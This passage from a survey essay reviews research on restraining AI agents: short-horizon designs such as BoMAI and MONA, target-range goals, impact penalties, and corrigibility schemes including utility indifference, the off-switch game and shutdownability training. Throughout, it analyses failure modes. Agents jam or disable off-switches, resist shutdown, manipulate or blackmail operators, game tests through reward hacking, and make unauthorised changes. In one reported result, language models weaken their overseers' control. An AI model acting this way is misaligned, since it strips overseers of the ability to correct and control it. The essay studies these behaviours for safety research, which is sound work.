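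To rule out such beliefs, Cohen and colleagues give a lower starting probability to world-models that need more memory to predict what happens during an episode. Each extra unit of memory multiplies the probability by a number β below 1. A model that tracks only the room needs less memory than one that also tracks how the outside world responds. If β is 0.1 and the dangerous model needs ten more units, it starts out ten billion times less probable than the harmless one. If both predict equally well, experience doesn't change that ratio, so the agent plans with the harmless model.

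From this they prove that, as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with harmless models approaches 1. They also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the human mentor who chooses its actions in some early episodes. BoMAI consults this mentor less and less over time.

The proofs need strong assumptions. The true description of the world must be among the models that the agent considers, which makes the algorithm far too demanding for any computer to run. The room must let no information out, and nobody may tamper with the machine. Every sufficiently accurate dangerous model must use more memory than the true one. To support this last assumption, Cohen and colleagues observe that successful game-playing programs use more memory in larger environments. This supports the general idea but is far from establishing the precise claim that the proof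 requires.

The safety result also covers only the agent's eventual behaviour. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent would learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible, but an agent that is dangerous only for its first few episodes could still do permanent harm.

Even a harmless BoMAI would aim to convince the operator rather than to be correct. If asked for a better paperclip machine, it might produce a persuasive design that does not work. Cohen and colleagues consider this tolerable, because people can test the design, discover the fault and try again. They take blackmail more seriously, since the agent could threaten damage outside the room to get a higher reward. They reply that BoMAI can act outside the room only through the operator, who could defeat the threat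 by leaving and doing nothing. That works if the operator knows which actions would carry out the threat, or can avoid acting at all.

BoMAI has no reason to rewrite itself to care about later episodes, or to resist such a change, because neither would earn it any reward in the current episode. Its short horizon is therefore stable only as long as no person or accident changes it.

### Short-sighted training without a sealed room

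Few companies would accept an AI that could only talk to one person in a locked room. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers limits that would suit ordinary AI systems. It judges that weakening optimisation in general would reduce performance too much, because it would weaken all of an agent's planning, good and bad. Short-sighted training looks more promising, since it need not harm performance over short periods.

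The main example is MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), a method that Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues tested in 2025. Developers train the agent on the immediate results of each step and on an overseer's judgement of whether that step is a good idea, but never on what happens later.

In test-driven programming, for example, a model first writes tests and then writes a program that has to pass them. If training rewards the model for passing at the end, it can learn to write weak tests that any program would pass. Under MONA, the model gets no credit for weak tests when the program later passes them, and the overseer can give them a low score as soon as the model writes them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that MONA prevented this kind of multi-step reward hacking in language-model agents, including in test-driven programming.

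The overseer still has to look ahead on the agent's behalf. If a strange-looking first step would lead to a much better program, an overseer who does not see why will reject it, and the agent will not learn to take it. The overseer will also approve a harmful step that looks sensible. MONA therefore prevents the agent from learning long schemes that its overseer does not understand, but it also blocks some good plans for the same reason.

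MONA limits what training rewards, but this does not necessarily limit the trained model's aims. The model might acquire long-term aims elsewhere, such as from the human text it was first trained on, and would then have no reason to preserve its short-sighted training in a successor.

### Aiming for a range

Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have proposed agents that do not maximise anything at the top level. Designers give such an agent an aspiration, which is a target range for the expected result, and it looks for behaviour that lands in the range. The paperclip agent might have to keep its expected output between 990 and 1,010. If one plan yields 900 paperclips on average and another 1,400, it can choose the second with a probability of 20%:

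0.8 × 900 + 0.2 × 1,400 = 1,000

On a longer task, the agent can update the target as it goes. If it has made 600 paperclips by Wednesday, it aims for 390 to 410 more. To know that a target is achievable, it needs only a plan that yields too little and one that yields too much. It does not have to find the best plan, so it avoids the search most likely to uncover a way to fool the camera.

Like Armstrong's satisficer, an agent with a target for the average outcome may accept wild gambles, such as a 0.1% chance of a million paperclips. But many plans usually meet the target, so designers can have the agent favour those with predictable results and few side effects. The agent must pursue these criteria mildly too, because if it maximised predictability, the problems of maximisation would return.

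The upper end of the range gives some protection when the agent can rewrite itself. A satisficer that wants at least 1,000 paperclips would accept a successor that makes as many as possible. An agent with a target range of 990 to 1,010 would reject that successor, because the successor's expected output is far above 1,010. But the agent could accept a successor that maximises the probability of finishing within that range, and this successor would have a reason to keep counting its paperclips for ever.

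## Can an agent's side effects be measured and limited?

An agent that aims for between 990 and 1,010 paperclips may still do damage along the way, because its goal covers only paperclips. The company could forbid each kind of damage separately, such as injuring workers or polluting the river. Or it could use an impact measure, a penalty for changing the world in general, so that the agent fills the order and leaves everything else roughly as it was.

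### Why a list of forbidden effects is never finished

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) describes how a list of forbidden harms grows. It might begin with a ban on killing people, then need clauses against imprisoning them or making them less happy or less free. A short list may be enough for a weak agent, which can do only a few kinds of harm. A stronger agent can affect the world in more ways, and its designers must foresee each of them.

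The difficulty of listing every side effect an agent should avoid resembles the frame problem in early AI research, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes discussed in 1969. Anyone who describes an action to a computer must also convey everything the action leaves unchanged. Painting a car changes its colour but not its weight, its owner or the weather. A complete list of forbidden side effects would have to cover nearly everything, since the agent should change very little.

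In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) describe the alternative as the "do nothing else" part of an instruction, which is easy to say but which they call elusive to formalise.

### The world with and without the agent

Armstrong and Levinstein give the agent the utility function

U = u − μR

where u scores the task, R measures the agent's impact and μ sets how much impact matters. To define R, they compare the world in which someone switches the AI on with the world in which nobody ever does. The agent needs a meaningful probability for the second world, so they suggest sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it.

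Every action changes something, if only the position of some atoms. Armstrong and Levinstein would therefore describe the world by millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of R is the largest difference the agent makes to the probability of any combination of values V:

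R = max over V of | P(V, if switched on) − P(V, if never switched on) |

These quantities don't have to matter to anyone. An agent that seized the world's industry would disturb many of them, whereas the effects of making 1,000 paperclips would be too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. Because the measure uses probabilities, it also leaves out effects the agent couldn't have predicted. In one example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who chooses Alice over Bob partly because he had apricots, and Alice wins a very close election. The AI could not have predicted this, so its impact counts as low.

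The agent itself has to estimate R, so the protection depends on how well the agent predicts the world. Armstrong and Levinstein also concede that an extremely powerful AI could take control and then set every listed quantity to any value, so the penalty has to deter it before then.

### Measuring the options an action closes off

Later researchers simplified the problem by asking what an agent could still do after each action. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from how easily the agent can reach one state of the world from another. In a predictable world,

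reachability = γ<sup>N</sup>

where N is the number of steps on the shortest route and γ is a number slightly below 1. If no route exists, reachability is 0. With γ = 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81, and one five steps away 0.59. The penalty, called relative reachability, is the average loss across all states:

impact = average over states s of max(reachability of s from the baseline − reachability of s from here, 0)

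The baseline is the state used for comparison, such as the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing. Breaking a vase makes every state with that vase intact unreachable. Breaking a hundred vases makes many more states unreachable, so the penalty is larger. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

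Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with a set of auxiliary goals, which need have nothing to do with the task. In the form that Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, use, an action's score is

task reward − λ × average over auxiliary goals of | Q(action) − Q(doing nothing) |

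Q is the highest total reward the agent could go on to earn for that auxiliary goal. Suppose the paperclip agent has two auxiliary goals, making nails and making springs. A fast action earns a task reward of 1 but overheats the wire machine, which shifts the two values by 0.9 and 0.7. A slower action earns 0.8 and shifts each by 0.1. With a weight λ of 0.5,

fast: 1 − 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.6

slow: 0.8 − 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.75

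The agent takes the slower action, although nobody told it to protect the machine. It would take the faster action if the weight were below about 0.29, and it would do nothing if the weight were above 8, because both actions would then score below zero.

AUP penalises gains as well as losses in an agent's ability to achieve other goals. An agent that bought ten factories would become better at making nails and springs, so AUP would penalise it for the extra power.

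The third method comes from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. They reason that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same place. When the current task ends, the agent receives a bonus:

bonus = β × average over possible future tasks of γ<sup>N</sup>

Here N is the number of steps the future task would take, and β is the largest value at which the agent still finishes the current task. An agent that has broken a vase loses the bonus for every future task that needs the vase.

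This bonus alone would give the agent a reason to take food away from a hungry person, since a future task might need the food. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a second agent that starts from the world as it would be by default. The bonus for each future task depends on whichever agent would take longer to complete it. If the person would eat the food by default, the second agent can never complete a task that needs it, so the first agent gains nothing by taking it. In a predictable world, this version creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

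### Compared with what?

Much of an impact measure's behaviour depends on its baseline. Researchers have tried three, and each can go wrong in its own way.

| Baseline | The agent compares the present with | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Stop other people from changing things |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Undo its own task after collecting the reward |
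| Stepwise inaction | The world if it had skipped only its latest action | Ignore damage that is already on its way |

In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baseline and measure in small gridworlds, where an agent moves from square to square. They trained each agent for 10,000 rounds, repeated each test 20 times and scaled the results so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the unwanted one.

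In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. With the starting-state baseline, agents using relative reachability or AUP scored 0 because they took the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it. In another gridworld, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it breaks. With the inaction baseline, most versions rescued the vase, collected the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to break. A paperclip agent with the same fault might deliver the order and then steal it back. With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability and AUP did well in these tests.

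Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli ran a similar comparison in five gridworlds. The agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on its belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. AUP with the stepwise baseline passed all five tests, while an agent with no penalty failed three and an earlier form of relative reachability failed two. As few as five random auxiliary goals were enough. But the successful agent had a perfect model of a very small world, and a version that learned without a model disabled the off-switch.

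The stepwise baseline also has problems, as an example from 2020 shows. An agent leaves a house to go to a shop, and wind through the open door will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. The agent is penalised for the expected damage when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is part of the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door behind it. A self-driving car on a winding road has a worse version of this problem. If the driver does nothing, the car crashes, so spilling coffee over the seats carries no penalty by comparison.

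Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend the inaction baseline, which runs the default from the beginning of the task. This again gives the agent a reason to return the vase to the belt, unless the measure counts only permanent losses. A rescued vase can still be broken later, so the rescue closes off no options and the agent has nothing to undo. But a measure that counts only losses does not penalise gaining power. When the 2018 experiments combined measures of this kind with the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the off-switch, because staying on opened up options. No design passed every test without a drawback elsewhere.

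The inaction baseline can also give an agent a reason to interfere with how people react to its work. If the customer likes the paperclips so much that it plans to open a second office, the agent has some reason to prevent the opening, because it would not have happened without the agent. The stepwise baseline reduces this problem by treating the customer's plans, once formed, as part of the default.

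### From dozens of states to billions

*SafeLife*, a computer game for testing side effects, is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread a long way. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced the game and stated that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could apply them to worlds as large as the game's.

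A year later, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied AUP to four *SafeLife* tasks. The agent earned points for building grey patterns or removing red cells, and its reward ignored nearby green patterns. To score side effects, they compared the green cells at the end with those that would have been there if the agent had never touched them. They used a single auxiliary goal, which a small neural network produced from random exploration. They trained most agents for 5 million steps on sets of eight levels and compared them with agents using the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

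| Task | Side effects under AUP, as a share of those without it | Reward under AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

Surprisingly, even one arbitrary goal helped. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern makes many different goals harder to achieve, so almost any of them can signal the damage. But much of the damage still occurred. The researchers tested the agents on the levels used for training, and side effects tended to increase with the number of levels. The agent's behaviour was also sensitive to the weight. Raising the weight's final value from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at still higher values it stopped moving.

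In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) called the early results promising for some types of side effect but found that important challenges remained.

### Impact penalties for language-model agents

Language-model agents send emails, edit files and search the web, and nobody can list all the states they might reach. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP to such agents by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from weaker AI overseers. An action's penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for that action and for a designated safe action.

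The method also adjusts the weight during use. After each step,

new weight = old weight + η × (loss − target)

With a target of 0.1 and a step size η of 0.1, a violation with a loss of 1 raises the weight by 0.09, and a step without a violation lowers it by 0.01. Nine clean steps cancel one violation, so the long-run violation rate settles at no more than one step in ten.

Overman and Bayati tested this on text adventure games in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as overseers, each watching for one kind of wrongdoing. In one game, over ten runs of 100 steps with no penalty, the rate of avoidable violations was 21.5% and the average reward was 54.0. With a target of 15%, the rate fell to 12.7% and the reward stayed about the same, at 55.5. With a target of 5%, the rate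 fell to 6.2%, but the reward fell too, to 39.5, not far above the 35.0 earned by always choosing the least harmful action. In a separate coding test, the method also kept the rate of sabotaged code close to the chosen target, though the agent solved fewer problems.

These overseers have to recognise harm, whereas AUP could use random goals without specifying what counts as harm. The method therefore loses part of the appeal of impact measures. It also controls an average rate, and Overman and Bayati warn that it is not well suited to very rare catastrophes.

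Other work on language models measures side effects without a general penalty. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task came with a list of the changes the user had authorised. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a customer about an outage, and the agent makes an unauthorised change if it also comments on an internal ticket.

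The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. Among runs counted as successful, the rate was 12.8%, or 4.1% when ambiguous requests were excluded. On those requests, the agent should have asked a question, and the test defined no goal that it could fail to meet. In a smaller study of three models, an instruction to ask for confirmation cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%, but task completion fell by 13 to 17 percentage points.

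One way to limit an agent's side effects is to list the changes it may make and forbid all others. Unlike a list of forbidden changes, this list doesn't have to anticipate every possible harm. The method works for an agent that edits a calendar, because software can record every change. It would not work for an agent whose purchase of wire affects a supplier, a river and a town, because software can't record all of those effects.

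Some developers instead restrict actions that are hard to undo, which is a rough form of reachability. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes POLAR, a guard that blocks such actions. It also describes a standard that lets developers label a tool "read-only" or "destructive", though the labels are only advisory.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) estimates how much an agent can influence its surroundings. A side-effect penalty could in principle use such an estimate, but Krakovna and colleagues had already found that penalising lost influence could miss some side effects. An agent that swapped the sushi on the conveyor belt for a vase might have as much influence as before, so it would not be penalised for the lost sushi.

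### Helpers, crowds and asteroids

AUP measures what the agent itself could achieve, so it can miss the effects of other machines the agent builds. If the agent builds a helper that obeys it, the agent becomes better at making nails and springs, and the penalty rises as intended. But if the helper acted independently and restricted the agent just enough to keep that ability unchanged, the penalty would be close to zero, however much the helper did. Armstrong and Levinstein's measure would include the helper's effects, because it compares whole worlds.

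Armstrong and Levinstein's measure can miss the combined impact of many agents. If 10,000 companies each run an agent that uses 0.01% of a region's wire, each agent has a tiny impact, but together they use all of it. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist. They call this a patch, and warn that people who keep patching a design will stop when they can no longer think of reasons why it is unsafe, whether or not it is safe.

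Some tasks are worth doing only because their effects are large. If an asteroid is heading for Earth, a low-impact AI that controls a laser will let it hit, because deflecting it would change almost everything. Gradually lowering μ, the weight on the impact penalty, from a very large value until the AI does something useful is risky, because a million small reductions might produce no action and the next one a dangerous action. There may be no safe value of μ, since news that the AI had done anything could affect economic policy and the future of AI.

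Armstrong and Levinstein's solution uses two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice works out the horizontal coordinate for the laser and Bob works out the vertical one, and each plans as if the other were switched off. If Bob were off, the laser would miss, so Alice's answer would have little impact, and the same holds for Bob. With both on, the laser hits the asteroid. The scheme fails if either AI can observe that the other is running, so it does not extend to robots that move around and see each other. It also requires people to know in advance which large effect they want.

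### Does a low-impact agent need a bounded goal?

Armstrong and Levinstein want u to have a maximum that the agent can easily approach, so that no gain on the task can outweigh a large impact. They intend R to have no maximum. But the version of R given above is a difference between two probabilities, so it cannot exceed 1. The penalty therefore cannot exceed μ, so an agent with an unlimited goal would accept it in exchange for enough paperclips.

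If filling the order is worth at most 1, the penalty never has to outweigh a gain of more than 1. A large enough μ then removes the agent's reason to seize the power station, as long as the seizure increases R.

Overman and Bayati prove a more general version. A weight is large enough to rule out every harmful action if it is at least

B / κ

where B is the most the agent could gain over the safe action and κ is the smallest penalty score of any harmful action. If B is 1 and κ is 0.05, a weight of 20 is enough, and an ordinary plan with a penalty score of 0.001 loses only 0.02. If the agent could gain a trillion paperclips, the weight would have to be 20 trillion. The same ordinary plan would then lose 20 billion for the sake of 1,000 paperclips, so the agent would do nothing. If the possible gain has no limit, no finite weight is enough. And if the overseers score some harmful action exactly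 like the safe one, κ is zero and no weight works even for a bounded goal.

Designers could replace the penalty with a fixed ceiling on impact, which the agent could not exceed however many more paperclips it would make. Krakovna and colleagues object that constraints are inflexible, since a ban on irreversible changes would stop an agent from breaking eggs for an omelette. In theory, a ceiling would restrain even an unbounded agent. But that agent would always use all the impact it was allowed and would benefit from any flaw in the measure, whereas an agent with 1,000 paperclips to make would gain little from finding one. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) combines both limits by ranking low impact, in a version of AUP, above the task and bounding the task reward. It enforces the ranking through weights, which an unlimited task reward could eventually outweigh.

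A penalty may also fail to survive self-modification. In Armstrong and Levinstein's design, the agent calculates R using its own system for estimating probabilities. If the designers carelessly define R as that system's output, the agent can alter the system so that it shows no impact. One reply is that an agent committed to low impact would make sure its later versions were too, but Armstrong and Levinstein do not find this fully reassuring. An agent with an unbounded goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, would have the strongest incentive to remove the penalty, because nothing else would limit its pursuit of that goal.

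## Can an agent be built to accept correction and shutdown?

An agent with an impact penalty still has to judge how much change is too much. Corrigibility, an agent's disposition to let its operators correct it or shut it down, limits the agent's authority instead. If the agent were reliably corrigible, the company could tell it to make as many paperclips as possible and stop it when the warehouse was full.

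Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, require four things of such an agent:

- It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, when they break, or at least reports the fault.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it rewrites itself, and builds new agents only if they are corrigible too.

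A paperclip maximiser has reason to violate all four, since shutdown or a new goal would leave it with fewer paperclips. Soares and colleagues oppose solving this by penalising deception and interference with the shutdown button, because the agent would then look for ways to mislead people that the designers hadn't defined as deception. They compare such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to compete with the heating coil. They want an agent that has no incentive to resist.

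An agent with an unlimited goal would not be safe just because it always obeyed. If it doubled its number of machines every day and its operators took ten days to notice, it would have 1,024 times as many when they stopped it. Corrigibility lets people cut a mistake short, but only if they notice it while they can still undo the damage.

### Paying the agent the same either way

Soares and colleagues focus on a single shutdown button. Their agent has a normal utility function, such as one that counts paperclips, and a second function that rewards it for shutting down after someone presses the button. The designers must decide how large that reward should be.

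Suppose the agent expects to make 1,000 paperclips if it keeps running, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press its shutdown button. It can jam the button, but would then make 100 fewer paperclips. If shutdown is worth nothing to the agent, leaving the button alone is worth 500 and jamming it is worth 900, so the agent jams it. If shutdown is worth 1,500, the agent gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. A shutdown reward of 1,000 removes both incentives, but only until the agent's expected output changes. If cheap wire raises that output to 5,000, the agent again has reason to jam the button.

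Utility indifference, a technique that Stuart Armstrong devised, adjusts the reward to keep the two cases equal:

reward after a press = shutdown score + expected normal utility without a press − expected shutdown score after a press

The agent then gets the same utility on average whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that it shuts down when the button is pressed, and that it will not give up any of its normal utility merely to change the probability of a press.

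For the same reason, the agent will not give up even one paperclip to keep the button working. Suppose it writes software for new wire machines, and making them obey the stop signal would take the time needed to make one paperclip. The agent leaves the signal out, because although machines that ignore a shutdown lower its shutdown score, the formula compensates for the whole loss. Utility indifference therefore fails the fourth requirement, on successors and self-modification.

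The agent also behaves as if nobody will ever press the button, which can lead it to press the button itself. In an example from Soares and colleagues, a coin toss gives the agent 10 units of utility for heads and none for tails, so watching the toss has an expected utility of 5. The agent can instead build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility without a press is 10, and the formula also gives the agent 10 after a press. The agent therefore rates building the arm twice as highly as watching, although the arm doesn't affect the coin. An agent that cannot reach its own button might instead commit to destructive acts after bad luck, so that people press the button. Limiting the goal would at least limit how attractive such gambles could look, whereas an unlimited goal always allows a larger possible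 gain.

*Human Control* (2023) identifies conditions under which indifference keeps an agent obedient. The person must stay vigilant, the agent must lose nothing by being cautious, and nothing the agent did earlier may leave it unable to obey, which includes being able to shut down any subagents. That last condition assumes that the problem of the wire machines does not arise. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a cruder version of indifference, which compensates the agent only for what it expects once it reaches the point where someone can press the button. Such an agent may still avoid reaching that point, or turn itself into an agent with no button.

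Later designs try to repair this. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) gives a utility maximiser an extra layer that it has an incentive to protect. It also warns that an agent whose goals people can amend may manipulate them into removing its constraints. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, converts nearly any goal into a corrigible one. The agent considers only the short term and picks the action with the highest predicted reward, where each prediction assumes it could block changes to its goal at no cost. Actually blocking a change doesn't raise that prediction, so the agent has no reason to try. Hudson shows that the converted goals also discourage deliberate self-modification, and reports corrigible behaviour in gridworlds and in language models prompted with the goal. In theory the original goal need not be bounded, but the tests were small, and corrigibility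 matters most in powerful agents.

### An agent that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, takes another approach. Its robot tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. The robot can carry out its plan without consulting the person, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or wait and let the person decide.

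Suppose the robot thinks its plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to the person, who knows which it is.

- Acting at once is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, because the person allows the good plan and stops the bad one.

The robot therefore gains by leaving its off-switch alone, but it gains less as it becomes more confident that the plan is good. If it is 99% sure, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9, and if it is certain, both are worth 10.

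But if the person decides wrongly 5% of the time, waiting is worth only 9.4 to the robot that is 99% sure, so the robot acts without permission. With equal stakes of 10, the robot defers only while it is more likely than the person to be wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly proves that when the person is imperfectly rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

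This is worrying because designers want the off-switch most when the robot is confident and wrong. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that maximises people's inner satisfaction and is unsure what produces it. It would be willing to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because its uncertainty does not extend to whether inner satisfaction is the right aim. The robot's deference in the off-switch game depends on the premise, spelled out in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), that its objective is the person's own utility.

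The size of the stakes matters too. For a plan that might bring a gain G or a loss L, the robot does better to wait when

p × G × e < (1 − p) × L × (1 − e)

where p is its probability that the plan is good and e is the person's error rate. The left side is what it expects to lose when the person blocks a good plan, and the right side is what it expects to save when the person stops a bad one. If p is 0.5, L is 10 and the person errs once in 1,000 decisions, the robot stops waiting once G exceeds 9,990. A goal with no upper limit can always supply such a gain, so deference is more secure when the task is bounded, unless the possible losses are just as large.

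A robot that values the person's utility has good reason to build successors that value it too. But it has no reason to keep those successors uncertain about what that utility is, and a successor that had learned more would defer less often.

### No preference about how long it runs

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) is about how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems suggesting that agents which satisfy some innocuous-seeming conditions will often interfere with the button, even when they must sacrifice something to do so. An earlier abstract of the paper adds that more patient agents will sacrifice more.

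Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the theorems describe an agent nobody has yet asked to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting from the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down can change an agent's preferences too, because it is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, and because an agent that respects people's wishes will also care about the request itself. This is a fair reply for agents that care about people to some extent, but it doesn't help with a pure paperclip maximiser. Thorstad would answer that somebody has to show such indifferent agents are likely.

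Thornley's own proposal is meant to work even for indifferent agents. His theorems assume the completeness axiom (that the agent can compare any two options), so he drops that axiom. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent from start to shutdown. The agent chooses at random between trajectories of different lengths, however good or bad either is.

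Such preferences can arise in everyday choices. Someone might always prefer mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, but choose at random between pistachio and either kind of mint. Giving each flavour a single score cannot represent these preferences, because pistachio would need the same score as both kinds of mint, and mint with chips must score higher than plain mint.

Thornley tests the idea on an agent whose only goal is to make more paperclips. The operators want to shut it down, and it can resist by giving up one paperclip, which makes it more likely to run for longer.

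| Length of life | If the agent allows shutdown | If the agent resists |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 0 paperclips (10% chance) |
| Two steps | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) |
| Average | 1.2 paperclips | 1.8 paperclips |

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown, because it expects 1.8 paperclips if it resists and 1.2 if it doesn't. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length of life. Allowing shutdown gives it more paperclips in a one-step life and more in a two-step life, so it always allows shutdown. It doesn't choose at random here, because both options give both lengths some probability. Thornley argues that a competent agent will always see its real choices as giving every length some probability, since it can never be certain how long it will run.

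The proof holds even for an agent that wants to make as many paperclips as possible, so this is the clearest case of a safeguard that does not require a bounded goal. But it applies only when resisting shutdown would make the agent worse off in some way. Suppose the agent could seize the factory next door, which would immediately give it more wire and also put the off-switch out of reach. If that meant more paperclips no matter how long the agent ran before shutdown, the agent would do it. An agent with only a small order to fill would have fewer reasons to take such actions.

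Agents with incomplete preferences can also accept a series of trades that leaves them paying for something they could have had free. An agent that noticed this might make its preferences complete. Thornley replies that the agent can protect itself by making a plan and sticking to it, so it has no need to change its preferences. His reply supports stability under self-modification, but he restricts his claims to shutdown and leaves aside the requirement that successors be corrigible. An agent that valued paperclips made after its own shutdown could still have reason to build a helper without an off-switch.

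### Training an agent not to mind

To produce such an agent, Thornley and his collaborators adjust its reward. The agent plays the same small game many times, each time choosing a short or a long run, and the reward for a coin is

λ<sup>a − (i − 1)/k</sup> × (value of the coin / most it could have collected in a run of that length)

Here i is the number of the current run, a is how many times the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant below 1. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, repeating the first choice in the second run multiplies the reward by 0.95, while switching multiplies it by 1.05. The agent cannot see or remember its earlier choices, so it cannot alternate. Its best policy is to choose each length half the time and then collect as much as it can. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues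 (2024) found that simple agents learn this policy in a gridworld.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on hundreds of gridworlds, each with a button that delays shutdown, and tested them on unfamiliar ones. They trained some agents to choose randomly between earlier and later shutdown, and others in the ordinary way. On a scale from 0 (always choosing the same shutdown time) to 1 (choosing evenly), the random choosers scored about 0.75 and the ordinary agents 0. The random choosers also collected about 74% of the coin value available before the shutdown time they chose, compared with 64% to 67% for the ordinary agents. The ordinary agents did better on the training grids, so the researchers suspect that random choice prevents an agent from memorising the grids.

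They also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on written descriptions of such games. In 1,000 test questions, an ordinary version always pressed the delay button and took the larger coin. The new version did so 436 times. In the other 564, it left the button alone and took the smaller coin, which was the best it could do in a short run.

A further test, closer to the real concern, used 100 scenarios in which the model could gain a higher expected reward by influencing a human overseer in a way that reduced oversight. The ordinary version did this 91% of the time and the new version 47%. The drop is large, but Thornley's theory implies a rate near zero, because not influencing the overseer was better at each length. A rate of 47% looks more like a model that has learned to choose at random. Cullen and colleagues leave for future work whether agents trained in this way ignore the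 probability of shutdown when outcomes are uncertain.

A later post, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, reports a test in which language models could give something up to influence when they were shut down. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the new training reduced the share of answers in which the models did this by 5 to 20 percentage points in all four models. Where influencing shutdown brought only a small benefit, the share fell by 17 to 27 points. The direction of these results is encouraging, but none of these systems was capable enough to resist much.

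Thorstad thinks the method sacrifices too much usefulness. Cullen and colleagues score an agent only against the best result for the run length it chose, so one that quits early can get a perfect score. Suppose a short run offers one coin and a long run offers 100. An ordinary agent takes the long run and collects 100, while an agent that chooses each run half the time averages 50.5. Thorstad compares the second agent's reasoning to that of a man who refuses to pay his taxes because, whether or not he goes to jail, he would be better off with the money. Thornley denies that his agent makes this mistake, since it has no preference for the longer run. But Thorstad objects that people often want an agent with that preference. Taken literally, Thornley's rule would stop the paperclip agent from spending a dollar to protect its computer from a flood.

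Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. They expect agents in realistic settings to behave like someone certain that they cannot affect when they will die, and such a person could still do good work. The loss would be smaller for short tasks, since an agent with an order due on Friday gains nothing from running until Sunday.

### Making corrigibility the main goal

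In all these designs, the agent has another goal that corrigibility must restrain. Max Harms proposes making corrigibility the agent's only goal. Such an agent would make paperclips because its operators asked for them, and if they told it to stop, it would have no separate interest in paperclips that conflicted with the instruction.

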